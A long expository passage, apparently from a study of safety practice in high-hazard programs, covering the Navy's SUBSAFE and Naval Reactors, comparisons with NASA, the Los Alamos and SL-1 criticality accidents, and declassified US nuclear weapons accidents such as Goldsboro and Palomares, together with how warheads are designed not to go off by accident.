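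SUBSAFE also divides authority. The program manager controls money and schedule but can choose only among solutions that a separate engineering authority has found acceptable, and a third office audits the result. Sullivan (2003), the admiral who then held the engineering authority, described the program to Congress after the loss of *Columbia*. In an earlier stage of its study, NASA (2002) watched Navy auditors for a week in Groton, Connecticut, where Electric Boat builds submarines, and found clear, achievable requirements and very few waivers.

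USS *Scorpion* sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Investigators considered a torpedo accident and a battery explosion, among other causes, but never settled on one. The Navy had put off the boat's full SUBSAFE work to shorten its overhaul, so *Scorpion* was not certified. No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the boat back to port.

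SUBSAFE probably prevented some submarine losses. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, the Navy lost three submarines at sea, one after a battery explosion, one in a collision, and *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, but it has lost one. Only *Thresher* sank from the kind of failure that SUBSAFE addresses. At a rate of one such loss in about 18 years, the Navy would have expected three or four in the 63 years since, and by the Poisson formula the chance of seeing none is about 3 percent. This evidence is weaker than the 3 percent suggests, because the earlier rate comes from a single sinking and the fleet has since become smaller and entirely nuclear. The SUBSAFE record does at least allow a before-and-after comparison, which isn't possible for Naval Reactors because it had strict rules from the start.

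SUBSAFE's dependence on written proof is also a weakness. For some three decades, a metallurgist at a private foundry in Tacoma, Washington, later owned by Bradken, faked strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarine hulls. Nobody caught her until 2017, when a colleague preparing to replace her noticed suspicious results. No hull failed, but many audits had missed the faked tests.

### What the outside studies observed

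NASA chose SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors because it already considered them highly reliable. It had five sessions with Naval Reactors between October 2002 and June 2003, about 25 hours in all, mostly briefings and including the *Challenger* seminar. Naval Reactors' own director of reactor safety helped write the descriptive chapters and signed off on their accuracy. The chapters are therefore a reliable guide to how the program is meant to work, but a weaker guide to what crews do at sea.

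The comparison with the shuttle program is more informative because it includes an organization that failed. NASA also told all its employees that they were responsible for safety, and it had a safety office, an anonymous reporting system and more outside reviewers than Naval Reactors had. It still lost two shuttles in 113 flights, so telling everyone they are responsible for safety can't be what made the Navy safe.

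Naval Reactors wrote requirements that its engineers could meet and enforced them, whereas NASA set goals that it knew the shuttle would often miss and signed a waiver each time. NASA also acknowledged that a naval reactor gives its crew much more time to recover from a fault than a shuttle gives its astronauts.

Formal structure explains less of the difference in safety records. In SUBSAFE, the people who set the engineering rules are independent of the program managers. In Naval Reactors, one director is in charge of both, and NASA noted that in this respect the shuttle program resembled Naval Reactors more than SUBSAFE did. Yet Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE both have good safety records, and the shuttle program's was much worse.

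The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, made its own comparison of NASA and the Navy programs in August 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch, managers had come to regard such strikes as a maintenance issue, and engineers who wanted pictures of the damage in orbit didn't get them. The board contrasted this with the Navy's practice of seeking out minority opinions, training on past disasters and keeping technical decisions away from schedule pressure. Its main recommendation was an independent engineering authority with control over all waivers, which is closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors. The comparison is biased toward finding faults at NASA, because the board investigated the agency in great depth, with subpoena-like access to emails and witnesses, but knew the Navy programs largely through the Navy's own descriptions.

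In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy*, his October testimony to Congress as director of Naval Reactors, Bowman (2003) attributed the program's success to its safety culture. He was careful about the lesson for others, calling himself "not qualified to make judgments" about the causes of the *Columbia* accident in the text that SpaceRef published.

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, an electricity company and aircraft carriers, including the nuclear-powered USS *Enterprise* and USS *Carl Vinson*. They went to sea repeatedly, watched flight operations and interviewed crews. They saw that the formal hierarchy loosened at busy moments, when people with the relevant knowledge made decisions regardless of rank, and that even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Their work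 led to high-reliability theory, the view that certain organizations can run hazardous systems for decades with almost no serious accidents. Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that this is not possible when the systems are complex and tightly coupled.

This fieldwork is the best direct observation of the group, but the researchers watched the flight deck, not the reactors. Flight decks have also had serious accidents. Fires aboard USS *Forrestal* in 1967 and USS *Enterprise* in 1969 killed 134 and 28 people, and a crash aboard USS *Nimitz* in 1981 killed 14.

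In *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* (1995), Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argued that a strong shared culture lets a submarine's rigid command structure work safely, because crew members who have absorbed the same training and values can check one another and act without waiting for orders. Bierly had been a submarine officer and knew firsthand how crews behave. The paper is a case study of one successful system, so it can't show that the culture caused the success.

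These researchers all started with organizations that had good records and then looked for what those organizations had in common. To learn whether the shared habits matter, one would also need to know how often organizations with the same habits have had disasters. The obvious comparison group is the Soviet submarine force, which no outside researcher could study this way. The Navy also decided who could come aboard and what they could see.

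Praise from other agencies does not fill the gap. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) called Naval Reactors a "model program" and noted that its radiation doses were well below those of the Energy Department as a whole. The White House budget office gave it the highest possible rating in *National Nuclear Security Administration*, partly for the safe operation of 102 reactors. The dose comparison is useful evidence, but the rating mostly reflects the accident record and so adds little separate evidence.

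### Cheating at Charleston

In February 2014 the Navy announced that senior enlisted instructors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing the answers to a qualification exam. A sailor had reported that a colleague offered him the answers. The Navy first estimated that 20 to 30 people had taken part. In August, Richardson told the Associated Press that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years, that the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and that another 10 were under criminal investigation.

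One sailor reported the cheating, as the program expects everyone to do, and the Navy took the suspects off reactor duty and made the case public almost immediately. But for seven years, exams, inspections and resident staff had failed to detect organized cheating among the people who trained new operators, at a site that Naval Reactors controls directly.

Other crews had broken the rules before. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on USS *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry for weeks and forged the records, and it relieved the captain of command. A few years later it punished sailors on USS *Memphis* for cheating on training exams.

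None of these cases led to a reactor accident, but they show that headquarters can receive false, reassuring paperwork, and a visiting researcher would have seen the same paperwork. They also make it harder to credit training alone for the clean accident record, because some operators evidently weren't as well qualified as their exam results suggested. The reactors' wide safety margins must also have helped prevent accidents.

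### What a company could copy

Private companies have copied part of the method. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and accredit their training. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. American plants had run for fewer than a thousand reactor-years before the accident, and have run for about four thousand since without another melted core. The institute isn't the only reason, since regulators also tightened their rules and owners changed their equipment. But long training, prompt reporting of small faults, written dissent and resident inspectors evidently don't require a government owner.

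Other features are harder to separate from the state. The director's eight-year term is set by law, so changing it takes Congress, whereas a company's board could break a promise of the same term to its safety chief. Naval Reactors pays the contractors who run its laboratories their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early, and many of its 30 to 35 critical suppliers sell a large part of their output to the program. It has no competitor in its own country. It also approves its own reactors: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new designs, but naval reactors don't need its license. A private operator with that much freedom from regulators would alarm most people, and Rickover himself listed checking by an independent source among his nine principles.

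### Does the method need a slow technology?

A common objection is that Rickover's method suits a technology that barely changes and an organization with one job. NASA's account supports this. The program's technical rules had built up over 50 years and more than 5,400 reactor-years, new procedures usually began as marked-up copies of old ones, and the laboratories did no other work. GAO had also listed a "focused mission" first among the lessons other programs could learn from Naval Reactors.

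The early history points the other way. When Rickover took over the nuclear power branch in 1948, nobody had built a reactor that could drive a ship, and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted General Electric to work on other kinds of reactor. Yang describes how Rickover developed two competing types of coolant in parallel and made his new engineers submit plans for 854 hours of study. *Nautilus* put to sea in January 1955, less than seven years later. The careful selection, the nightly reading of drafts and the engineers stationed at contractors' sites all date from this period, when both the technology and the mission were unsettled.

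Rickover could slow the technology's development once he had a design that worked, as he did when he settled on pressurized water reactors. The Soviet navy continued with liquid metal reactors and built the Alfa class, which could outrun any American submarine. The US Navy accepted slower submarines, and Rickover had enough authority and enough friends in Congress to maintain that choice.

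## Accident investigations: Los Alamos criticality accidents and the SL-1 reactor

Runaway chain reactions killed six people at American government sites between 1945 and 1961, three at Los Alamos and three at a small Army reactor in Idaho. Nobody died that way in Rickover's naval reactor program, which was also part of the Atomic Energy Commission. Investigators established how each accident happened and, in most cases, what people had known beforehand.

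### One core, two deaths

In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos worked by hand to measure how much neutron-reflecting material it took to bring a bomb core to the edge of criticality. The core involved in both of the early deaths weighed 6.2 kilograms and was about nine centimetres across.

On the night of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around the core. Only an Army guard was with him, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. His neutron counters showed that the last brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he pulled the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the middle of the pile. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, which stopped the reaction. He received about 510 rem, an often fatal dose, and died 25 days later. The guard received about 50 rem.

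*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), the standard catalogue, lists Daghlian's accident as the third unplanned chain reaction in a Los Alamos experiment that year. In response, the laboratory revised its rules to require at least two people and at least two neutron counters with an audible signal for this kind of experiment. Staff also began to discuss machines that could do the work by remote control.

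On May 21, 1946, nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring the same core close to criticality, this time using a pair of beryllium shells as the reflector. He lowered the upper shell with his thumb in a hole at the top. One edge touched the lower shell, and the tip of a screwdriver propped up the opposite edge. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin threw it off, probably within half a second, but he had received about 2,100 rem. He died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

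The burst released about enough heat to bring a mug of water to a boil and did not break the core's nickel plating.

### Why it happened again

The Linda Hall Library recounts that secrecy kept Daghlian's story from the public for years. But Slotin had worked with Daghlian and knew how he died, so ignorance of the first accident can't explain the second.

The new rules governed how people behaved around the core but still let them stand next to it. Slotin's demonstration satisfied the two-person rule, which in this case only exposed more people to radiation. The counters did not help because nobody could react to a click before the shell fell shut. Slotin had replaced the usual spacers with the screwdriver. He had also done the maneuver many times, and each success made the method look safer than it was.

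The laboratory had taken one physical precaution. In 1946 it chose a remote canyon, Pajarito, for this work because isolation "would protect others from radiation," according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory (2017) history of the site. The remote location did not protect the experimenters themselves.

After Slotin's death the laboratory stopped the experiments, and when they resumed, the operators sat a quarter of a mile away. Between 1949 and 1962 Los Alamos had eight more accidental chain reactions in experiments and research reactors, and none of them seriously exposed anyone. The staff still made mistakes. In 1952 two people independently made a calculation error, nobody plotted the graph that the rules required, and the staff brought together too much uranium. In 1957 a burst about twelve times the normal size warped the uranium of a test reactor called Lady Godiva. Both times the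 operators were too far away to be hurt.

### Cecil Kelley, 1958

Operators in the chemical plants worked within arm's reach of the tanks, so distance could not protect them. They relied instead on written limits and on keeping plutonium out of large vessels.

Cecil Kelley was an experienced operator at a Los Alamos plant that recovered plutonium from weak residues, in liquids that normally held less than a tenth of a gram of plutonium per liter. On December 30, 1958, the last working day before the New Year's holiday, the usual flow between vessels was interrupted for an inventory. Someone washed plutonium-rich solids, which should have been handled separately, out of two vessels, and the mixture ended up in a tank one meter wide. Memorial University's *The Los Alamos "Cecil Kelly" Accident, December 1958* adds that the plutonium had built up unnoticed over years, while the plant wrote off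 each small shortfall as a loss down the drain.

The liquid in the tank had separated into two layers, with 3.1 kilograms of plutonium in the upper one. That layer was 203 millimetres thick and would have been critical at 210. Kelley looked through a sight glass and switched on the stirrer. The blades pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the layer in the middle, and within about a second it went critical. Further stirring ended the reaction by mixing the two layers into a solution too dilute to go critical in any quantity. Kelley's upper body received about 12,000 rem, and he died a day and a half later. Two people who came to help received 134 and 53 rem.

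The laboratory's criticality safety committee had reviewed the whole area about a month earlier. It knew the tanks were the wrong shape, and there was a plan to replace them with pipes six inches wide. The written controls had worked for more than seven years, so the committee accepted them for the six to eight months that the replacement would take. Seven years without an accident was only weak evidence that the risk was small, as with the Navy's reactor record, and here the risk was evidently not small.

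A more direct warning had come in June at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee. Uranium solution leaked through a valve and drained into a 55-gallon drum, also during the restart after an inventory. Eight people received between 29 and 461 rem. The plant was running again within three days.

After Kelley's death, Los Alamos installed the narrow pipes before it restarted the plant. The shutdown lasted about six weeks, so a job scheduled to take six months or more took much less time once it had priority.

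### SL-1

SL-1 was a small reactor at the Atomic Energy Commission's testing station in the Idaho desert, a prototype for plants to heat and power remote Army bases. Argonne, one of the commission's laboratories, designed it. Combustion Engineering, a private contractor, ran it with a crew of soldiers and sailors.

The SL-1 reactor had been shut down for maintenance since December 23, 1960. On the evening of January 3, 1961, two Army men, John Byrnes and Richard McKinley, and a Navy man, Richard Legg, were on top of it, reconnecting the control rods to their drives. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches by hand, but someone lifted it about 20 inches.

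According to Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?*, the reactor would have gone critical with its central control rod raised about 16 or 17 inches, and it went prompt critical at about 20. A prompt critical reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons that make a reactor controllable. The power rose to nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the rated level, in a pulse that lasted about four milliseconds. Steam and the heating of the fuel then shut the reaction down.

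The explosion that followed was mechanical. The crew had left the vessel only partly full for the maintenance work, with an air gap above the water. The steam drove the water up across the gap and into the lid, an effect called water hammer. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962* put the pressure at up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, nearly 700 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel jumped about nine feet, sheared off its pipes, hit the ceiling and dropped back into place. The total nuclear energy released was 130 megawatt-seconds, roughly the electricity an American house uses in a day. All three men died of blast injuries rather than radiation.

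### Known faults

The day after the explosion, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager appointed five people to investigate. Their findings, in the commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), include faults that the contractor and the commission's operating staff had known about.

Moving one rod could start the SL-1 reactor. Nothing mechanical limited how far or how fast a person could pull it, and the written procedure didn't explain the danger.

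SL-1's control rods often stuck. Most witnesses blamed the seals, which had long caused trouble, but a chief operator thought the channels around the rods were getting narrower. He cited a dummy rod that had fitted one channel only after workers cut several inches off its end. The board thought that people were so used to the seal trouble that they had probably failed to recognize a new problem.

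Strips containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, were also deteriorating. They had bowed between their welds, which may have narrowed the rod channels, and the core was losing boron. This loss brought the shut-down reactor closer to criticality, so a rod didn't have to be pulled out as far to start it. A formal review of the problem recommended ending the routine fuel inspections and continuing to run the reactor.

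The board concluded that a "prudent operator" would have stopped for a thorough review. But once the design had passed its safety review, before the reactor started, the commission's licensing staff and safety advisers had no duty to look at it again unless something changed significantly. In late 1960 the Idaho office allowed the plant to run at up to 4.7 megawatts instead of the original 3, and decided that this was not a significant change. Nobody independent of the operating organization routinely audited the plant.

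SL-1 had no single responsible office like the one Rickover had built. Responsibility ran from the crew through the contractor and the Idaho office to three headquarters divisions, and the board found that the commission had not clearly assigned the job of checking safety. The board absolved the military crew as a group and held the contractor immediately responsible. It found that others shared responsibility, up through the commission to the general manager, who had appointed the board.

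### The missing motive

In May 1961 the board couldn't say with certainty what had started the explosion. It thought a person was very unlikely to pull the rod that far and that fast by accident, unless the rod had been stuck and suddenly came free while someone was pulling hard on it. The board's summary, *Report on the SL-1 Incident* (Nelson, 1961), put the energy at 50 megawatt-seconds, less than half the later figure.

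General Electric spent the next fourteen months taking the reactor apart. It found the central rod jammed in its channel at the 20-inch position, and a manual lift was the only explanation it found that fitted the evidence. Its investigators also built a mock-up and had men of different strengths lift an identical rod, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*.

Investigators established how the SL-1 control rod moved, but not why someone pulled it. All three men were dead, nobody was in the control room, and the nuclear instruments were off, so there was no record of the last seconds. Rumors of suicide and of a quarrel over a woman have circulated ever since, and Atomic Insights describes its own account of the motive as conjecture.

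Robert Wilson, one of the commissioners, told Congress that in future designs, moving a single rod could not make a reactor go critical. The reactor would then stay shut down whether a worker pulled a rod too far because it was stuck, as a prank or to commit suicide. Wilson also blamed the contractor for leaving operating decisions to unqualified people, and wanted independent groups to appraise every reactor periodically. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2024), this discussion headed off a separate congressional investigation of SL-1.

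The commission investigated the accident at its own reactor, as Los Alamos had investigated Kelley's. The SL-1 board bluntly criticized the commission, so self-investigation doesn't have to be a whitewash. The weakness of self-oversight showed before the accident, when the commission knew about each fault and nobody outside it was in a position to insist on a shutdown.

### Sixty accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues list 60 criticality accidents up to 1999. Twenty-two happened in process plants, where a chain reaction should never occur, and 38 in experiments and research reactors, where people approach criticality deliberately. The following counts come from their dated entries. One Canadian accident has no exact date and is counted under the 1950s.

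| Period | Process plants: US | Process plants: Soviet Union and Russia | Process plants: elsewhere | Experiments and research reactors: all countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1950s | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 22 |
| 1960s | 3 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 24 |
| 1970s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1990s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **13** | **2** | **38** | **60** |

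Across both categories, the United States had 33 accidents and 7 deaths, and the Soviet Union and Russia had 19 accidents and 10 deaths. Other countries had eight accidents and four deaths, including two deaths at Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999.

Soviet process plants had 13 accidents and American ones had 7, which is weak evidence that the Soviet plants were less safe. If both countries had the same accident rate and did the same amount of work, the Soviet plants would by chance have 13 or more of the 20 accidents about one time in eight.

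The previous edition of the catalogue, from 1989, described eight process accidents, seven of them American and none Soviet. All 13 Soviet and Russian process accidents entered the list after the Cold War, when American and Russian scientists began to work together. Anyone who used the 1989 edition to compare the two countries' process plants would have found more accidents in the United States, although the Soviet Union had had more.

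### What the accidents had in common

No process accident had a single cause, and equipment failure played a minor part or none. Of the 22 accidents, 21 involved solutions or slurries, which take the shape of their container. McLaughlin and colleagues call the human element the dominant cause in every case, and assign some responsibility to supervisors, senior managers and regulators each time. Operators misheard concentrations over the telephone, and shifts failed to pass on what had gone wrong. In at least one fatal accident, a supervisor improvised to fix a problem before management discovered it.

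Blaming these accidents on "human error" can mislead, because the most effective remedies changed the equipment. Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all process vessels there were the wrong shape to prevent a chain reaction, since wide tanks gave the highest output. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. Pouring too much solution into a wide tank can start a chain reaction that kills the operator, but a narrow pipe prevents it.

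Investigations start from an accident, so they can't show how many plants had wide tanks, hurried shifts and vague instructions but no accident. Nobody counted how many times workers moved plutonium safely, so there is no equivalent of the reactor-year for calculating an accident rate. McLaughlin concedes in *Process criticality accident likelihoods, and emergency planning* that estimates of the risk are subjective, largely because there are too few accidents for statistics.

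### Why accidents became rare

American process plants had six criticality accidents in the seven years from 1958 to 1964. At that rate they would have had about 48 more by 2020, but they had only one, in 1978, and chance can't explain a drop that large. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) lists none anywhere since 1999.

Some of the drop in accidents could be due to less work. The United States stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964 and closed most of its plutonium reactors over the following years. The Soviet Union is the better test, because it kept making both materials in large quantities into the 1980s. Its plants had ten process accidents between 1957 and 1968 and only one in the next twenty years, so they must have become safer.

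McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the improvement in criticality safety to narrow vessels, staff who worked only on criticality, better measurements of critical masses, and written standards. The experts who ran the critical experiments drafted the first American safety guide in 1957 on their own initiative. These changes came in over the same few years, so it is impossible to tell from the accident record how much each contributed. State-run programs made most of these changes without an outside regulator, but only after people had died.

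### The 2013 shutdown at Los Alamos

On June 27, 2013, the director of Los Alamos stopped plutonium work at PF-4, the laboratory's main plutonium building and the only American plant able to make the plutonium cores of warheads. Davis and Verhaagen (2013), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending June 28, 2013*, wrote that he acted on problems found in reviews of procedures and criticality safety. They were on-site staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the weapons sites' outside adviser.

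PF-4 had 15 violations of criticality rules in the first half of that year, about as many as in all of 2011 or 2012, according to a trade-press article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization. The rise may partly reflect closer checking, but not all the violations were paperwork errors. In August 2011, technicians there placed plutonium rods side by side for a photograph, closer together than the rules allowed.

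In a letter that July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) reported "significant non-compliances" with criticality requirements. It said some were long-standing, and it identified flaws in both federal oversight and the contractor's own checks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) called the pause precautionary. Three years later, in June 2016, some operations still had not restarted.

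The long shutdown shows how much safety standards had risen. Y-12 restarted within three days of exposing eight people to radiation in 1958, while the 2013 shutdown at Los Alamos lasted years even though the violations had hurt nobody. But the habits behind the old accidents had returned at the laboratory where Daghlian, Slotin and Kelley died and whose staff wrote the catalogue. Outside inspectors helped find the problems before there was an accident.

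As late as June 2017, federal officials acknowledged that PF-4 needed more trained engineers to keep the problems from recurring, according to the Associated Press' *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab* (2017). Narrow vessels help prevent criticality accidents without ongoing attention, but a laboratory has to keep hiring and training its criticality specialists.

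## Declassified files: nuclear weapons accidents and false warnings

The United States has never set off a nuclear weapon by accident, and as far as anyone knows, neither has any other country. The evidence on how close the United States came was secret for decades, but journalists and historians have since obtained much of it through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agency records.

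### Thirty-two accidents, or many more

In September 1980 a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. The explosion led the Pentagon to draw up a public list of its nuclear accidents, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). That list, the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, has 32 entries. An unexpected event counted as an accident if a weapon or one of its components exploded, burned, caused contamination or went missing, if the event endangered the public, or if an unauthorized launch could have started a war.

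Twenty-seven of the 32 accidents involved aircraft, and all but one happened before mid-1968. One entry lists only the Atlantic, spring 1968 and the words "Details remain classified." The place and date fit the loss of USS *Scorpion*, which was carrying nuclear torpedoes.

The number of accidents depends on the definition. The department's first list, in 1968, had 17, but its later researchers dropped two, including a Navy warhead that was dented in an eight-foot fall. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, point out that the current list also omits four Thor missile accidents at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The department told reporters about at least two of these at the time, and Maggelet and Oskins don't know why the list omits the four.

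The military's internal lists are far longer. One of them, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, was intended for commanders responsible for the weapons and runs to 225 pages. The journalist Eric Schlosser drew on such records for his 2013 book *Command and Control*. The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) reports that he counted at least 700 accidents and incidents. According to another tally, cited in the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, at least 1,200 weapons were involved in some kind of incident between 1950 and 1968.

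Most of these events were minor. In a typical one, a handler lost his balance while loading a warhead onto a truck. So the gap between 32 and 700 doesn't show that the Pentagon hid hundreds of catastrophes. But according to Schlosser, the services reported accidents poorly before 1959, so nobody has a complete count for the years when crews were least experienced.

### Goldsboro, 1961

In the early 1950s, crews usually kept a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they might need to use the weapon. A bomb that burned or fell with the capsule out could not cause a nuclear explosion. From about 1958 the armed forces received "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the plutonium or enriched uranium sat permanently inside the high explosive. These weapons were ready for immediate use, and their safety depended on switches. In August 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower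 that the probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero."

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 lost its right wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The plane was on airborne alert, the Strategic Air Command's practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. Three of the eight crew members died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out as the plane broke up. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

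Engineers from Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and safety parts of American weapons, examined both bombs. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a Sandia review that traced what happened to the bomb whose parachute opened. Normally, a crew member would pull a pin from the cockpit to let the bomb's generator start, but the twisting of the bomb bay pulled it instead. As the bomb fell away, a cable came out and the generator supplied power. Pressure switches then closed, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The only step missing was that the crew had never moved the ready-safe switch, which they controlled from the cockpit, off "safe."

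The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its ready-safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A part of the bomb containing uranium is still buried under a field. Crews dug 50 feet without reaching it, and the Air Force bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

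Parker Jones, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the case in a 1969 memo subtitled "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb." It responded to a popular account by the physicist Ralph Lapp, which Jones thought was careless with facts but right on the main point. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarizes his reasoning: of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, one was no use in the air and the breakup defeated two more, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch." Jones thought it credible that a short circuit could have reached the arming line during the breakup. The bomb then "could have given a nuclear burst," he wrote in a passage quoted by Making Light.

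Michael Maggelet, co-author of a book of declassified accident reports, disagrees. In *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (2013), he argues that a crew had to complete at least 19 checklist steps to drop an armed bomb, that two other safety switches also held, and that neither bomb came close to a nuclear explosion.

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different bombs. Maggelet's strongest evidence, the battery that never came on, concerns the bomb that fell without a parachute. The National Security Archive made a similar mistake in 2014, when it first named that bomb as the closer call and then corrected itself. Jones's worry fits the other bomb, whose batteries did come on. The checklist doesn't settle much either, because the breakup had already completed several of the crew's steps.

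The two accounts of the parachuted bomb conflict. According to Sandia's 1961 investigators, its 1987 review and a film it made for its staff, only the ready-safe switch prevented a nuclear detonation. The National Security Archive (2022) published fuller versions of the 1961 reports, which also describe the arming sequence as normal except for that switch. Maggelet bases his claim about two more switches on declassified technical histories. The engineers who took the bomb apart are the better source, but parts of the record remain secret.

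In the film, Sandia's engineers recalled more than thirty earlier incidents in which this type of switch had operated by accident. Maggelet accepts that there were about three dozen, but says only the switch moved each time and the rest of the weapon stayed unarmed. That is reassuring for a bomb sitting in a bomb bay, but at Goldsboro, on Sandia's account, everything else had already operated, so a moved switch would have been enough.

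Nobody can calculate the probability of a detonation, because nobody knows how often an aircraft breaking apart would cause the necessary short circuit. Officials have also exaggerated the story. *Brush with Catastrophe?* recounts that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, told reporters years later that the bomb had gone through all but one of "six or seven steps" toward detonation, whereas Jones had counted four safety mechanisms. The accurate account is still alarming, because only one of those four mechanisms worked on a 4-megaton bomb.

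### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On January 17, 1966, another B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, a village on the southern coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen died. One of the plane's four hydrogen bombs came down on land without exploding, and another sank in the Mediterranean, where the Navy recovered it on April 7. The high explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground, which scattered plutonium over the land but produced no nuclear yield. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

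On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule, the American air base in northwestern Greenland. The plane crashed on the sea ice seven miles from the runway, and six of the seven crew members survived. Fire destroyed all four nuclear bombs on board. The cleanup took four months and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Strategic Air Command ended airborne alert that year. The Department of Defense gives the accidents as one reason, along with the cost of the flights and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack.

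The Arkansas accident, near the town of Damascus, started during routine maintenance of a Titan II, a missile with pressurized tanks of liquid fuel. A repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the site and sent in specialists. About eight and a half hours after the puncture, the fuel vapor exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 others. The explosion threw the 9-megaton warhead out of the silo, and recovery teams found it intact, with no contamination.

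These three accidents had ordinary causes: a refueling error, a cabin fire and a dropped tool. Bombers will crash and people will drop things, so a weapon must not produce a nuclear explosion when that happens.

### How designers keep a bomb from going off

A fission bomb, which also serves as the trigger of a hydrogen bomb, works by compressing a ball of plutonium called the pit. Detonators set off the high explosive around the pit at several points at almost the same instant, and the pressure from all sides makes the plutonium dense enough for *k* to rise far above 1. If a bullet or a fall sets off the explosive at only one point, the uneven blast tends to blow the pit apart before much fission can happen. A weapon is "one-point safe" if the pit reliably blows apart in this way. The two explosions at Palomares tested this property, and neither caused much fission.

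One-point safety can't prevent a nuclear explosion if the bomb's own electronics fire all the detonators together. In a burning aircraft, solder can melt and connect a battery to the firing circuit, according to Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. The weapon could then detonate as designed, with its full yield.

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. If a warhead's conventional explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The shape of the nuclear parts must ensure this without an added safety device. The chance that an electrical fault or other malfunction causes a nuclear detonation before launch must be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions,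 and no more than one in a million for each accident.

Sandia's design for keeping stray electricity from firing a warhead dates from 1972. Drell, Foster and Townes describe it in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990). A barrier encloses the parts that fire the warhead, and power can get in only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. The ready-safe switch at Goldsboro, by contrast, responded to an ordinary 28-volt signal, which a short circuit might supply.

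Tests and analysis suggest that each strong link fails in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. If two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one in a million, which meets the target. But they may not fail independently, because a fire hot enough to melt one may melt the other. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part the bomb needs in order to fire, such as a capacitor, and build it to break at a lower temperature than the strong links can withstand. A fire should then disable the warhead before the strong links fail.

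Another improvement, insensitive high explosive, entered the stockpile in 1979 and makes an accident less likely to scatter plutonium. Conventional high explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive type withstands impacts up to about 1,200. An explosion turns plutonium into a fine dust that lungs retain. Drell and his colleagues estimate that one detonated warhead could contaminate about a hundred square kilometers, compared with roughly one for a fire. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional type, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier and bulkier for the same yield.

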